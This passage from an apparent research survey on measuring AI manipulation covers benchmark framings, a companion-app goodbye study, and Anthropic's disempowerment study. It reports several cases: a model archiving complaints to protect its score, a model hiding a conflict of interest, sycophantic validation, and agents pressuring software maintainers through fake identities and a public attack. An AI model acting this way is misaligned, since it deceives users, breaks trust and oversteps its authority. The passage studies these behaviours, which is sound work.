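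If this holds generally, no single score can describe how manipulative a model is. But six models are few for such a comparison, and the tasks don't all measure the same thing. The debate score depends on whether the jurors changed their minds, which is a form of efficacy, while the sales score counts bad answers whether or not the buyer believes them. The DeepMind results suggest that these two kinds of measure can give different results even within one task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, however, working on tendencies such as risk aversion, found that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks. They didn't study manipulation, which may be less stable than other tendencies, or researchers may not yet have found a consistent way to measure it.

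Zaman and colleagues also conclude that only stating an incentive in a prompt has little effect. Telling the seller that it would earn 100 points per sale hardly changed its answers. Jiang and colleagues saw a rise when they offered models 100 points, but they added other advice at the same time. However, the incentive in the committee task was also only stated, and it had a considerable effect. A stated performance target in the inbox task also had a considerable effect on Gemini and Grok, but not on the other four models.

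### Minimal framing

The minimal framing is the closest of the five to unprompted behaviour because its instructions neither forbid nor invite manipulation. It still gives the model a goal, as a seller or a committee member with a favourite, and the model may have an incentive to succeed.

In the inbox task, the models differed sharply. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged zero suppression under every framing, including the minimal one, and GPT-5.5's suppression rose markedly only when a selfish framing accompanied a moderate incentive. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to sort email for a product manager called Alex and that messages about billing complaints would count against its performance. It archived all four important complaints, including one from a customer who was about to cancel. It handled all six important messages on other subjects correctly, and Alex would have had no reason to suspect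 that anything was missing.

Other sample runs with minimal framing show how much the results depend on the scoring. In one bargaining run, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 had to state how much they valued the tokens. The first copy's true value was 1 and the second's was 80. The first proposed that they both say 1, then that they both say 10. The second refused to misstate its own value and suggested that they both say 80, since the first would lose nothing by it. The first agreed, and the scoring rule recorded its false statement as a lie. But it is hard to see who was manipulated, since the other party had proposed the statement.

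In a debate run, GPT-5.5 had to argue against the claim that Missouri repealed its school segregation laws about 22 years after the Supreme Court ruled against segregation. It argued that the laws had had no force since the ruling and that removing them from the books later wasn't a real repeal. Its opponent conceded, and the jurors' average belief in the claim fell by 47 points. The scoring rule counted this as manipulation because the claim was true, even though the model had openly argued about the meaning of "repeal", as a lawyer might.

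In a committee run, a model with a link to the weakest of four conference speakers gave that speaker its highest total, 62 out of 80, while one neutral evaluator gave the same speaker 29. The biased rating is easier to call manipulation because the model concealed the link. The committee wasn't persuaded, and the speaker finished last. These runs show what models can do without encouragement, but not how often they do it.

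Results under explicit permission may poorly predict behaviour under minimal framing. Zaman and colleagues ranked models by how strongly they responded to the full range of framings, from prohibition to permission, and again by how strongly they responded to only the middle three. The two rankings were almost exactly opposite in the committee task (correlation −0.943), but broadly agreed in three of the other four tasks compared.

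### Goodbyes in companion apps

Products on the market offer evidence about what happens when the *user* hasn't asked for manipulation, although outsiders can't see the operators' instructions. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people coded them.

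The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental well-being, had none. The headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and the average across all six apps is about 31%.

The coders counted a reply as manipulative if it matched one of six tactics, such as implying that the user's departure hurts the chatbot, and they didn't need to know why the app produced it. One tactic, carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye, could simply be a failure to understand. De Freitas and colleagues interpret the results in terms of design, because the apps earn money from engagement and the one devoted to well-being behaved differently. That fits the incentive account, but it doesn't show whether the companies wrote such lines into the apps' instructions, rewarded them in training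 or merely failed to remove them.

Because the researchers couldn't change the apps, they tested the tactics' effects with their own chatbot. They had 1,161 people talk to it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, assigned at random. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards in the experiment |
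|---|---|---|
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 |
| Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 1.46 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 16% | 3.60 |
| Claims that the user can't leave | 13% | 1.59 |
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 |

Here the researchers did assign the tactics at random, so the replies must have caused the differences. All five tactics kept people talking longer, but the apps' most common tactic was among the less effective. The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It contains no guilt, fear or threat, and a judge looking for DeepMind's eight cues would probably not flag it.

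Counting messages also exaggerates the effect. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving, and many were only being polite. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed, even when the chatbot said that it existed solely for them. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt may take longer than 15 minutes of conversation to develop, so people who have talked to a companion for months might react differently.

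### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Larger studies of real use have to rely on transcripts. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's Claude chatbot during one week in December 2025. Language models rated the conversations, so the researchers didn't have to read them.

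The study looked for *disempowerment*. Under its definition, a conversation disempowers a user if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic or their actions less in line with their values. This definition is close to those based on harm and endorsement, and it doesn't require intent, covertness or any particular tactic. Transcripts seldom show a person's deeper values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

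Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. The researchers found signs that users had adopted and acted on a distorted view in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a lower bound because people may act on bad advice without mentioning it. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software.

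Claude seldom seems to have started it. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. For example, some users came to believe that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude kept confirming it. These users often sought the confirmation and built on it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average, so training on approval could encourage the same behaviour.

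None of these figures measures the rate of manipulation. The scale classifies fabricated information as severe, so the patient whose model invents a side effect would count even if the model did so by mistake. The study also counts users who hand their decisions to Claude of their own accord, which may be unwise but isn't necessarily manipulation.

The study by Sharma and colleagues misses directed manipulation almost entirely. An initial filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. Some of the remaining users asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word, and the scripts included psychologically manipulative tactics. The study counts these conversations because the sender may be giving up his own judgement, and its figures leave out the person who receives the messages.

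### Pressure on a software maintainer

Models that act on the internet can reach people who never chose to talk to them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran a security test 122 times with several models. In August 2026 it reported that in 10 of these runs a model had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It then used fake online identities it had created to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

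According to The Record, the model did this without human instruction, but the testers had made it easier. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that they gave the models internet access, didn't tell them to avoid using it and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The testers were also unsure how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario.

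This case doesn't fit neatly into the three conditions. Nobody had given the model a persuasive goal, but it had a task that the maintainer was blocking. Goal-only prompting can evidently lead to manipulation even when the goal doesn't involve influencing people.

The institute counted an action if nobody had authorised it and it targeted someone real, so the 19 actions include hacking attempts that manipulated no one. Its description of the fake identities relies more on functional intent, because the institute says the model used them *in an attempt* to get the code approved.

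A similar case has occurred outside testing. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, to make him reverse his rejection of its code. Anthropic calls this coercion, whereas the institute calls the fake identities social engineering. Both agents pressured a maintainer to accept their code, but the matplotlib maintainer knew where the pressure came from, while the fake identities were meant to look like independent people.
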